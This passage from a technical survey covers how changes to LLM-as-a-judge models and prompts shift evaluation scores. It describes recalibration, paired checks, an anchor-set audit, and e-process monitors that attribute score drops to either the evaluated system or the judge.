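| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 → −23 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30 → −40 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five changes were too large to be chance. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a team can't assume a newer judge will be stricter.

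### Why agreement changed too

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version changes the judge's severity while agreement with human scores stays within 0.02. This prediction failed, as agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. The result for the fifth, Llama, was inconclusive.

The definition of weighted kappa suggests why. If $J$ is the judge's score for an essay, $H$ the human score for the same essay and $H'$ the human score for an essay picked at random, then

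$$\kappa=1-\frac{\mathbb E(J-H)^2}{\mathbb E(J-H')^2}.$$

Suppose that the judge's and the humans' scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, correlate at $r$, and differ by $b$ on average. The formula then becomes

$$\kappa=\frac{2\sigma^2 r}{2\sigma^2+b^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, kappa is 0.50 if the judge and human averages are equal and 0.33 if they differ by one standard deviation. Kappa falls when a new judge moves away from the human average, as Sonnet 4.6 did, and rises when it moves closer, as Nova 2 Lite did. The gap is squared, so its direction doesn't matter. Llama went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too severe, which probably explains why its kappa hardly changed. This 71-point shift would not have been visible on a dashboard that showed only kappa.

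### Changes of origin, order and resolution

An average can't show everything that changes when a new judge takes over. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item $x$ as

$$s(x)=g\big(w\cdot z(x)+b\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, $w$ contains their weights, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ converts the total into a mark. A new version can change $b$ (the origin of the scale), $w$ (which affects the order of the items) or $g$ (which affects the resolution).

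The table shows five invented items. The pass mark is 6, and the team funds the top two.

| Item | Old judge | New judge, origin changed | New judge, order changed | New judge, resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

A change of origin moves every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Item C now fails, but D and E are still the top two. Adding one point to the new scores recalibrates them.

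The new judge may rank items differently without changing the mean score. The top two are now A and C, although the average is still 6. Recalibration cannot help, because no conversion that preserves the ranking can turn the old scores into the new ones. Suppose the old judge gave soundness a weight of 0.75 and novelty 0.25, and the new judge reverses the weights. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty drops from 7 to 5, while one with 7 for both stays at 7. Both had the same old score, so the old score alone can't predict the new one. The team has to keep the old judge or rescore all the items it wants to compare.

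When a judge loses resolution, it gives nearly everything the same score, so its scores no longer distinguish good items from bad ones. The higher mean can be mistaken for leniency. Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge, at least with its current prompt and settings.

### Three model families on research proposals

Zhang and Yang tested this on 348 research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions. They chose 48 as anchors, which are fixed items that a team rescores to check a judge. Twelve anchors were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. The researchers ran openly available models themselves to be sure which weights produced each score.

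| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors, in standard deviations | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The Qwen update mainly shifted all scores by a similar amount, whereas the Gemma update changed how the judge ranked proposals. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was much stricter on proposals that human reviewers had rated poorly and more lenient on those they had rated highly. This was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, while the other five judges had correlations of 0.29 to 0.35. Recalibrating Gemma 4 to match its predecessor would therefore make little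 sense.

Mistral's scores became less discriminating with version 3.2, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score even though it wrote a different justification for each. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so the problem was in converting its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores. Version 3.2 did not have this problem when it judged 48 pieces of code, half of which had a bug, although it was much more lenient than version 3.1.

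The 59% turnover is weaker evidence of the failure than the 93% of proposals that share one score. At most 7% of the proposals can score above that tie, so a tie-breaking rule must pick most of the top 30%. A selection unrelated to the old one would replace about 70%. The old Mistral was unreliable too, since scoring the proposals with it a second time replaced 38% of its own top 30%. In that follow-up, the turnover between versions was only 14 percentage points above the average turnover when each version scored the proposals again, which implies a total of about 34%. With so many ties, both the 59% and the 34% depend heavily on the tie-breaking rule.

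To test whether the newer judges differed because they knew more about the topics, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The relevant facts covered few of the proposals' real weaknesses, so an expert's notes might still have narrowed the gap.

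### When most scores are close to the pass mark

A change of origin alters the most pass/fail results when many items are just above or below the pass mark. Guo had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. Ratings run from 1 to 4, and Guo counted 3 and 4 as votes to accept. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a slightly stricter model could turn a large share of acceptances into rejections.

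The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn submissions, and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 submissions. The rankings changed much less. The two Opus versions' estimates of where each of 57 papers ranked among all submissions correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points.

Guo also told the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly. With this prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the 24 papers in the main sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, so stating the acceptance rate did not make their ratings comparable.

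To find the source of the change, Guo removed all ratings from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's criticisms. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with Opus 5.5's lowered the accepted share by 35 points, averaged over the two raters, so much of the change came from what the newer model wrote about the papers. After another model rewrote the reviews in neutral language, Opus 5.5's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the papers for more than 80% of the weaknesses from each version.

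It is still unclear which version's verdicts are better. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of the main sample, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Guo plans to compare the models' verdicts with the conference's decisions in December 2026.

### Upgrades without gains, and edited prompts

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human-labeled items. After a correction for 18 comparisons, the only clear gains came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next larger one, on two of the four sets. On the harder of these, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant difference.

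Judges with the same accuracy can give different verdicts. Two that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of items if they make their mistakes on different ones. Reversing the order of the two answers being compared changed 14.7% of verdicts even for the newest MiniMax release.

Changing a judge's prompt can affect its scores as much as changing the model. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study for ICLR 2026, Yuchen Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight stored outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. With the original prompt, the average score was 0 out of 10, and the judge marked all eight outputs as breaking the required format. With the second and third versions, the averages were 8 and 10, and the judge marked none as breaking it. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but the result is reason enough not to combine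 scores from different judge prompts in one chart.

To test a method for continuously attributing alarms, Li created judge drift both by switching to a smaller judge model and by giving the original model a harsher prompt. The harsher prompt reserved the top mark for flawless answers and asked for the lower mark in doubtful cases.

### Recalibration

To recalibrate a judge, a team has it score items that people have already scored and uses the differences to correct its later scores. Sunkavalli tested this after seeing the main results, so the tests were not preregistered. The table shows the root mean squared error on new Portuguese essays, which gives large errors extra weight, averaged over the judges.

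| Correction | Essays with human scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 points |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Multiply and add a constant | 100 | 154 |
| Match the distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays gave most of the benefit, but a large error remained even with 100. A constant corrects a judge's average severity but not its disagreements with people about particular essays. In two of the four sets of English essays, the judges also scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low, so no single constant would suit both.

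With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. After recalibration with 100 essays, this fell to 10%, but the judge now passed another 16% that should have failed, so about a quarter of its pass/fail decisions were still wrong.

Recalibration worked better for comparing group averages across versions. If a school had replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, its students' average score would have appeared to fall by 133 points. Recalibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline on average across trials, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of them.

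Zhang and Yang had less success with a conversion from old to new scores,

$$s_{\text{new}}\approx\gamma\,s_{\text{old}}+\delta.$$

They estimated $\gamma$ and $\delta$ from 24 anchors and required the conversion to explain at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The conversion failed this test for both Qwen and Gemma. When they used 40 or more randomly chosen proposals instead, the conversion typically explained over three-quarters of the average gap for Qwen. For Gemma, it still missed the target in 77% of trials with 80 proposals. Even a conversion based on all the proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another, as the model predicts for a change of order.

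### Repeated scoring

Some teams have a judge score each item several times and use the average. If $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between essays and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between repeated scores of the same essay, the reliability of an average of $k$ scores is

$$\phi(k)=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_r^2/k}.$$

Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one score, and the other three needed two scores. Much of the remaining variation came from the sampling temperature of 0.7, so lowering the temperature would have made the scores steadier at no extra cost.

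Steadier scores were not more accurate. Sonnet 4.6's typical error was 243 points even after averaging three scores. Correcting for its constant severity of 189 points would leave an error of $\sqrt{243^2-189^2}\approx153$ points, and averaging more scores would not reduce the severity or the remaining error by much. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was less accurate than a second trained human rater.

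Majority voting also helps less when all the votes come from one model, because their errors are far from independent. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time. For the smallest Qwen3 model, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

### A paired check on 20 essays

A team can detect a change in severity by having both versions of the judge score the same essays and testing whether the average difference is zero. This requires no human scores, and a team that has stored the old judge's scores doesn't need access to the old judge either.

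Comparing the same essays removes the variation between good and bad ones. If the differences have a standard deviation of $s$, detecting an average shift of $d$ with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

$$n\approx7.84\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

essays. In Sunkavalli's data, $s$ was between 47 and 104 points. With a value of 70, a 45-point shift requires about 19 essays. If the two versions scored different essays, his variance estimates imply that the same shift would require about 146 per version.

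With 20 essays, the check detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was 4–6%. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift required about 100 essays. A similar check on weighted kappa detected the 133-point Sonnet shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it couldn't show how many points to add or subtract.

The paired check tests only the average, so in the five-item example it would miss the change of order and report the loss of resolution as leniency.

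### The 200-call audit

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that checks for all three kinds of change before a new judge goes into use. Scoring 48 anchors twice with each version takes 192 calls. The team makes the checks in this order:

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | more than half of the scores are the same, or the judge barely separates sound from flawed items | do not use the new judge |
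| Order | the versions' rankings differ more than two runs of either version do | rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| Origin | pass or fail decisions differ on more than 10% of items | recalibrate |

The resolution check flagged the new Mistral reliably only because it includes the share of identical scores. The test of sound against flawed items flagged it in just 51% of random redraws of the anchors. About 24 anchors were enough for the judges that still worked, as long as the set included both sound and flawed items.

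The order check is harder to use. In all three families, the rankings differed more between versions than between two runs of either version, so a team that followed the table strictly would rescore even with Qwen. The same was true of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but Zhang and Yang recommend recalibration for that pair. When they tested the audit on it and on two DeepSeek models, they applied only the resolution and origin checks. A team would have to decide how much extra reordering it can accept.

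The two tests on commercial models are still useful because the researchers had set the limits beforehand. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash. All four judges clearly separated sound from flawed proposals, and the audit recommended recalibration for both pairs. The researchers checked this advice for GPT on 220 other proposals, where recalibration reduced the two versions' disagreement from 33% to 19% of pass-or-fail decisions. They did not do this check for DeepSeek.

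### Why constructed examples can mislead

Gemma 4 seemed much stricter on the anchors than on the other proposals. Part of the reason may be the mix of items, since the shift depended on a proposal's quality. Compared with Gemma 3, it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. A set with equal numbers of each would show an average shift of

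$$\frac{0.80-0.20-0.43}{3}\approx0.06$$

towards strictness. If half of the set were weak and a quarter each were average and strong, the shift would be about 0.24, although the judge is the same. Test designers often add flawed examples to make sure that a judge can recognise them, and this can exaggerate a shift in its average score.

Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the spread of scores within the set, so an unusually narrow or wide spread also changes the result. The anchors can understate a shift as well. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the 220 other proposals. Constructed examples are good for checking resolution, but a team should measure the average shift on a random sample of its own recent items.

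### What pinning can prevent

Pinning a judge means requesting a specific dated version instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer model. If the team also keeps the prompt and settings unchanged, it prevents the most common kinds of judge drift and can decide when to upgrade.

The supplier can still withdraw the version. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform classified Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and ended the researcher's access to it. The next scheduled check, which used a fixed set of 12 essays, revealed this when the service refused all 12 requests. Such a set can also reveal a change in scores, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

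A dated name also doesn't guarantee that the weights and the software around them stay the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge an agent that adapted to its verdicts. In May 2026, habits the agent had learned on one type of task strongly affected its behavior on another in all eight runs, but in June the effect was absent from all eight. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update. However, both batches went through the same intermediary service, and the effect was back when Liu repeated the test through a different one on 27 June, so a fault at the first service could explain the change equally well.

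A team that runs an open model itself can keep the exact weights and software unchanged, so no supplier can alter the judge. The team still has to recheck the judge when the items it evaluates change, because the same judge can be unsuitable for a new task, as Mistral Small 3.2 was for research proposals.

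## Separating a changed system from a changed judge with human-labelled anchors

Zhang and Yang's audit helps a team that knows it is about to replace its judge. If the supplier changes the judge without notice, the team sees only a falling score and can't tell whether its product has become worse. Li's *Who Drifted* presents a monitor for this situation that runs continuously and attributes each alarm to the system or the judge. It does this by having the current judge regularly rescore an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with stored human labels.

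### A cheap judge corrected by a better one

Li's main monitor uses two language models to score the product's answers. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every answer, and a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a sample. A score from the strong judge cost about $0.0016, eight times as much as one from the cheap judge.

The monitor treats the strong judge's scores as the truth and uses them to correct the cheap ones, a technique called prediction-powered inference. If the cheap judge gives scores $c_i$ to all $N$ answers and the strong judge gives scores $s_j$ to $n$ of them, the estimated mean is

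$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-c_j).$$

Suppose the cheap judge scores 1,000 of the support assistant's answers and gives them 0.88 on average. The strong judge scores a random 300 of them. On those 300, the cheap judge's average is 0.87 and the strong judge's is 0.79, so the cheap judge's scores are 0.08 too high on average. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80.

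This removes the cheap judge's bias whatever its size, so a change in that judge doesn't distort the monitor's results. A change in the strong judge still distorts them, because nothing corrects for it.

The cheap scores help more when they follow the strong ones more closely. In Li's data the two judges correlated at 0.81 on helpfulness. If their scores are equally spread out, the estimate in the example is then as precise as one from about 530 strong scores alone. On verbosity the correlation was only 0.23, and the same calculation gives about 220, which is worse than ignoring the cheap judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by multiplying the cheap scores by a weight, estimated from recent data, that approaches zero when those scores carry no information.

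An e-process updates after every item, so the correction must be applied to each answer separately. If the monitor sends each answer to the strong judge with probability $\pi$, it can count a sampled answer as $c+(s-c)/\pi$ and any other answer as $c$, where $c$ is the cheap judge's score and $s$ is the strong judge's. Suppose the cheap judge gives an answer 0.9, the strong judge would give it 0.6, and $\pi=0.3$. The answer counts as −0.1 if it is sampled and 0.9 if not, so on average it counts as 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.60, which is the strong judge's score.

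Li runs a separate e-process for each combination of topic and rubric. One of the two datasets has six topics and five rubrics, which makes 30 e-processes. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%, each one must reach 30/0.1 = 300 to raise an alarm. When answers on one topic became much worse and the strong judge scored 30% of traffic, the monitor missed the change in 5% of runs despite this stricter threshold, compared with 58% when it pooled the topics.

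### The anchor set and its e-process

In Li's main configuration there are 200 anchors. After every fifth live answer, the monitor picks one at random and has the strong judge score it again. The gap between the judge's score $s$ and the stored human score $h$ lies between −1 and 1, so it has to be rescaled for betting:

$$g=\frac{s-h+1}{2}.$$

Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all the anchors once, which gives the baseline average $g_0$. To detect a stricter judge, the sceptic multiplies the stake by $1+\lambda(g_0-g)$ each time the judge rescores an anchor. A second bet, with the sign of $g_0-g$ reversed, detects a more lenient judge.

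Suppose the judge normally scores 0.04 higher than people do, so $g_0=0.52$, and $\lambda$ is 2. For an anchor with a human score of 0.75, the stake is multiplied by 1.04 if the judge gives 0.75, by 1.29 if it gives 0.5, and by 0.79 if it gives 1. A judge that has become stricter gives more low scores, so the stake grows. With five rubrics and two directions there are ten such bets, and the alarm sounds when the stake in any of them reaches 10/0.1 = 100.

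Each of these numbers depends only on a stored output, its stored label and the current judge, so a change in the monitored system can't affect them. If the product gets worse and the judge stays the same, any anchor alarm is false, and the probability of such an alarm is at most 10% however long the monitor runs.

That protection does not apply in the other direction. A stricter judge also lowers the scores of live answers, so it can set off the main alarm even though the product is as good as before.

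### The guard window

After a main alarm, the monitor waits for $W$ more live answers before it blames the system. If $T_{\text{sys}}$ is the item at which the main alarm sounds and $T_{\text{anc}}$ the item at which the anchor alarm sounds, with $\infty$ for an alarm that never comes, the verdict is

$$\begin{cases}\text{none}&\text{if neither alarm sounds,}\\ \text{system}&\text{if } T_{\text{sys}}+W<T_{\text{anc}},\\ \text{judge}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

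With a guard window of 300 items and a main alarm at item 700, an anchor alarm at item 900 gives the verdict "judge". If no anchor alarm has come by item 1,000, the verdict is "system". A wider window delays the "system" verdict but doesn't produce more false "judge" verdicts.

The verdict is "judge" even when the product has also become worse, because the main monitor relies on the strong judge's scores. The team has to recalibrate the judge before it can tell whether the product has become worse.

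The rule gives the wrong verdict if the judge changes and the anchor evidence accumulates too slowly. Suppose the monitor rescores one anchor for every 20 live answers and sends 30% of live answers to the strong judge. Over 300 answers, it collects 90 live scores from the changed judge but only 15 anchor scores. The main alarm will probably fire well before the anchor alarm, and the guard window can expire before the anchor alarm fires.

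Li tested this on simulated streams by lowering all of the strong judge's scores by about 0.25. The table shows how many of 60 runs ended in each verdict on the first dataset, with a guard window of 50.

| Anchors | Verdict | Nothing changed | System changed | Judge changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, one per 5 answers | none | 58 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 200, one per 5 answers | system | 0 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
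| 200, one per 5 answers | judge | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 50, one per 20 answers | none | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, one per 20 answers | system | 0 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| 50, one per 20 answers | judge | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |

With too few anchors, the monitor still raised an alarm in every run where the judge had changed. But in 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed, the alarm would have led engineers to look for a fault in a healthy product.

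A team could avoid much of this problem by rescoring 200 randomly drawn anchors as soon as the main alarm sounds. This would cost about 31 cents and provide as many anchor scores as the team would otherwise collect over 1,000 live answers, at one anchor for every five answers. The e-process remains valid because the decision to rescore uses only past data.

### A different model and a stricter prompt

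Li's two datasets have 1,498 items each, all with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items in which the change came after item 300.

To imitate an unannounced version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge was more lenient by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five HelpSteer2 rubrics and by 0.03 to 0.07 on TL;DR. Flash is a smaller type of model than Pro, so this change may have been larger than a supplier's minor update. In the other test, Li kept the same judge but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most HelpSteer2 scores by 0.04 to 0.15 and the TL;DR scores by 0.10 to 0.23.

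The table covers runs in which only the judge changed. The guard window for the stricter prompt was 300.

| Change | Dataset | Verdict "judge" | Verdict "system" | Median delay in live answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 498 |
| Different model | TL;DR | 50 of 60 | 0 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 57 of 60 | 3 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 60 of 60 | 0 | 205 |

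The different judge model never led to a false "system" verdict, partly because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. Detecting the judge change took many anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored per 20 answers, the monitor detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on either dataset.

The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it lowers scores and can set off the main alarm. On HelpSteer2, 10 of 60 runs ended in a wrong "system" verdict with a guard window of 50, compared with 3 at 300. When the product also got worse, 7 of 60 runs still ended in "system" with the wider window. Li counts these as errors too, although the verdict is partly right. On TL;DR, the wider window removed all such errors in the table's 120 runs (Li's text gives 240).

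This configuration cost roughly 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, and up to 73% with the widest window. For a million answers a month at Li's prices, 64% is about $1,000 instead of $1,560. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points, the sample of live answers for 30 and the anchors for 20. A busy service could spend a much smaller share on anchors, because detection depends on the number of anchors. The median delay for the stricter prompt was 370 answers, or only 74 rescored anchors, which cost about 12 cents.

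The experiments leave out the random variation in a live judge's scores from call to call. Li had each judge score each item once and reused the stored scores in all the simulations, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor exactly the same score. In deployment, this variation makes the normal gap $g_0$ slightly wrong if the team measures it only once. In a monitor that never stops, even a small error in $g_0$ could eventually cause a false alarm. Averaging several scores per anchor at the start would reduce this error.

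### Rolling z-tests, Page-Hinkley and the e-process

Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first, a rolling z-test, compares the average of the most recent gaps with the normal average and raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. It repeats the test after every rescored anchor, with no correction for repeated testing. The second is the Page-Hinkley test, which AI Stupid Level also uses. Li set its alarm limit using 60 simulated streams in which nothing changed, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

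In each cell, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR.

| Method | False alarms, no change | Found different model | Found stricter prompt | Median delay, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 370, 205 |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 138, 72 |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 530, 248 |

The z-test's apparent speed is misleading. It raised an alarm in every run with a changed judge, but in 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs the alarm came before the change. It also raised an alarm in three-quarters of the unchanged streams, so an alarm gave almost no evidence of a change. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* found a similar problem in simulated 30-day monitoring, where the population stability index, another common method, produced frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 items per batch.

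The z-test's failure was predictable, because Li compared an uncorrected test with a method that limits false alarms over the whole run. A z-test with a stricter threshold, calibrated in the same way as Page-Hinkley, would have been a more informative comparison. Li's result still shows that teams shouldn't use the uncorrected version.

Page-Hinkley is the more serious alternative. It stayed within its false-alarm budget but usually missed the lenient model on HelpSteer2. This may be partly because the test ignores average shifts smaller than its tolerance $\delta$, and the lenient model changed scores by at most 0.07. Calibration is also less reliable than a guarantee that holds by construction. In a separate comparison of main monitors, Li calibrated another classical method, Shiryaev-Roberts, to a false-alarm rate of about 10%, but the rate on new streams was 26.7%.

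The e-process may lose its speed advantage in a monitor that has run for months. Li sets the size of each bet from the average deviation so far. In the experiments, only about 60 anchor scores preceded the change, so after 60 more, half of the data used to set the bet came from the changed judge. After 10,000 normal scores, 60 scores from a changed judge would make up less than 1% of the data, and the bets would probably stay tiny for a long time. Page-Hinkley has a similar weakness because its running mean includes the whole past, but it resets its sum during healthy periods. Restarting the e-process regularly would help, but the lifetime guarantee would no longer hold.

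### Regressions that the main monitor missed

The monitor was less successful at detecting a worse product. In the first table of verdicts, it missed 17 of 60 regressions on HelpSteer2, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of live answers, and 2 of 60 on TL;DR. Li also tested cheaper ways of using the strong judge. In the "rising" rows below, the monitor starts with a small sample and enlarges it as the stake grows. The delays cover only runs that raised an alarm, and the costs exclude the anchors.

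| Share scored by the strong judge | Regressions missed | Median delay | Cost compared with scoring everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 2% | 95% | 750 answers | 21% |
| Rising from 10% | 53% | 706 | 28% |
| Always 20% | 50% | about 660 | 33% |
| Always 30% | 28% | about 585 | 43% |
| All answers | 2% | 327 | 100% |

None of these settings produced a false alarm in 60 unchanged streams, although the limit allowed 10%. The threshold of 300 therefore seems stricter than necessary over 1,200 items.

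Li designed these regressions to be hard to detect. After item 300, the answers to creative-writing requests came only from items that the strong judge had rated low for helpfulness and the cheap judge had rated high. The cheap judge could hardly detect such a change, and three methods that used only its scores missed 92% or more of the regressions. A real fault that both judges recognise would be easier to detect. The answers also had little variety, since the regression in the table reused 21 items and a more severe version repeated a single one.

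Results differed even more between rubrics. Outside mathematics, the monitor detected 80–100% of regressions in correctness and coherence, 45–95% in helpfulness, at most 25% in verbosity and none in complexity. In mathematics, it detected none on the rubrics Li tested. When the monitor misses a regression, it returns the verdict "none", so a team could mistake a missed regression for a healthy product. Before relying on the monitor, the team can insert known bad answers for each topic and rubric and count the alarms.

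### What the human labels contribute

The anchor alarm doesn't depend on the human labels being right. Because the anchors and their labels are fixed, the average human score is the same every time. If the average gap changes from 0.04 to −0.11, the judge's average must have fallen by 0.15. The team could detect the same shift by using the old judge's stored scores in place of the human ones, as the paired check on 20 essays does. This would probably reveal the shift sooner, since two judges from one family tend to agree more closely with each other than with people. On helpfulness, the scores of Li's old and new models correlated at 0.88.

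The human labels help the team decide what to do after an alarm. If a judge used to score 0.10 higher than people on average and now scores 0.02 higher, its average is closer to theirs, and the team may want to keep the changed judge.

This use requires labels that reflect current standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They included only pairs of models that hadn't changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which would be about 20 points in a year. This share also rose among votes from the same internet address. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so people became harder to satisfy without changing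 which model they preferred.

Visitors wrote their own prompts, so harder prompts could produce the same trend. The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for language, topic and difficulty, but they didn't have the text of the prompts. The finding is strong enough to cast doubt on a two-year-old anchor label.

Li acknowledges that the labels can become outdated. If customers come to expect more and the judge stays the same, the judge becomes too lenient, but neither alarm sounds. If the team then updates the judge's prompt to match customers' new expectations, the anchor alarm correctly reports a changed judge, but the judge now disagrees more with the old labels, so the improvement looks like a fault. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically and leaves open how often.

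### Anchors that no longer resemble the traffic

A judge can also become less accurate without changing, because it receives new kinds of answers. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PromptOps* with conversations from online shops. They repeatedly revised a judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to human ratings on a five-point scale, then abruptly changed the mix of ratings after item 214. They did not revise the prompt between items 163 and 265, so the judge was the same just before and after the shift.

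With one revision method, a GPT-5.4-nano judge's average error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points. With another, a Gemma 4 judge's error rose from 0.34 to 1.04. Fixed anchors would not have revealed either increase. But a Gemma judge whose revisions only selected example answers kept its error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout. Each figure is the median of three runs on one type of artificial stream, so the sizes are rough.

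A similar problem arises when the judge does change, but mainly on answers that are rare among the anchors. Suppose a new judge is 0.02 stricter on billing answers and 0.10 stricter on refund answers. If 80% of the anchors are billing answers and the rest are refund answers, the average shift on the anchors is 0.036. If refunds have grown to half of the traffic, the shift in live scores is 0.06. Weighting the refund anchors more heavily corrects this, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two conditions for such reweighting. The right label for a given item must be the same in both settings, and the old sample must include every kind of item that now occurs, so reweighting cannot make up for a topic that has no anchors. The difference can be large. In *When Rubrics Backfire*, edits to a judge's rubric that passed the usual benchmark checks lowered its accuracy on the intended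 type of text by up to 27.9%.

Li's anchor alarm also tests only averages. On correctness, the different model changed the average by 0.008 although it gave a different score to 30% of the items. Scores on other rubrics moved enough to set off the alarm, but it could miss a judge that only reordered items, like Gemma 4 in Zhang and Yang's study. Because Li pools all topics, a shift of 0.2 in one-sixth of the anchors moves the overall average by only about 0.03.

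Netflix uses fresh human labels to keep its evaluation current as its traffic changes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short texts explaining why a viewer might like a film or series. During tests, people rated about 300 new explanations a week. When the judges' agreement with these ratings fell too far, a program revised the rubrics, and a person reviewed the changes before they were used. The new ratings were also added to a benchmark that began with about 900 examples.

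By the standard sample-size formula, 300 human labels a week are enough to detect a fall in the judge's agreement with people from 90% to 82% with 80% power. Detecting smaller changes takes several weeks. When the share of explanations that pass at the first attempt falls and stays low, Kong and colleagues attribute the fall to the model that writes the explanations rather than the judge. A stricter judge would also lower that share, so this conclusion is safe only while the judge's agreement with people stays stable.

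Fresh labels alone can't show whether the judge or its material has changed, but together with anchors they narrow down the cause:

| Judge's scores on anchors | Agreement with people on new items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Lower | The judge has become worse |
| Changed | Same or higher | The judge has changed without harm |
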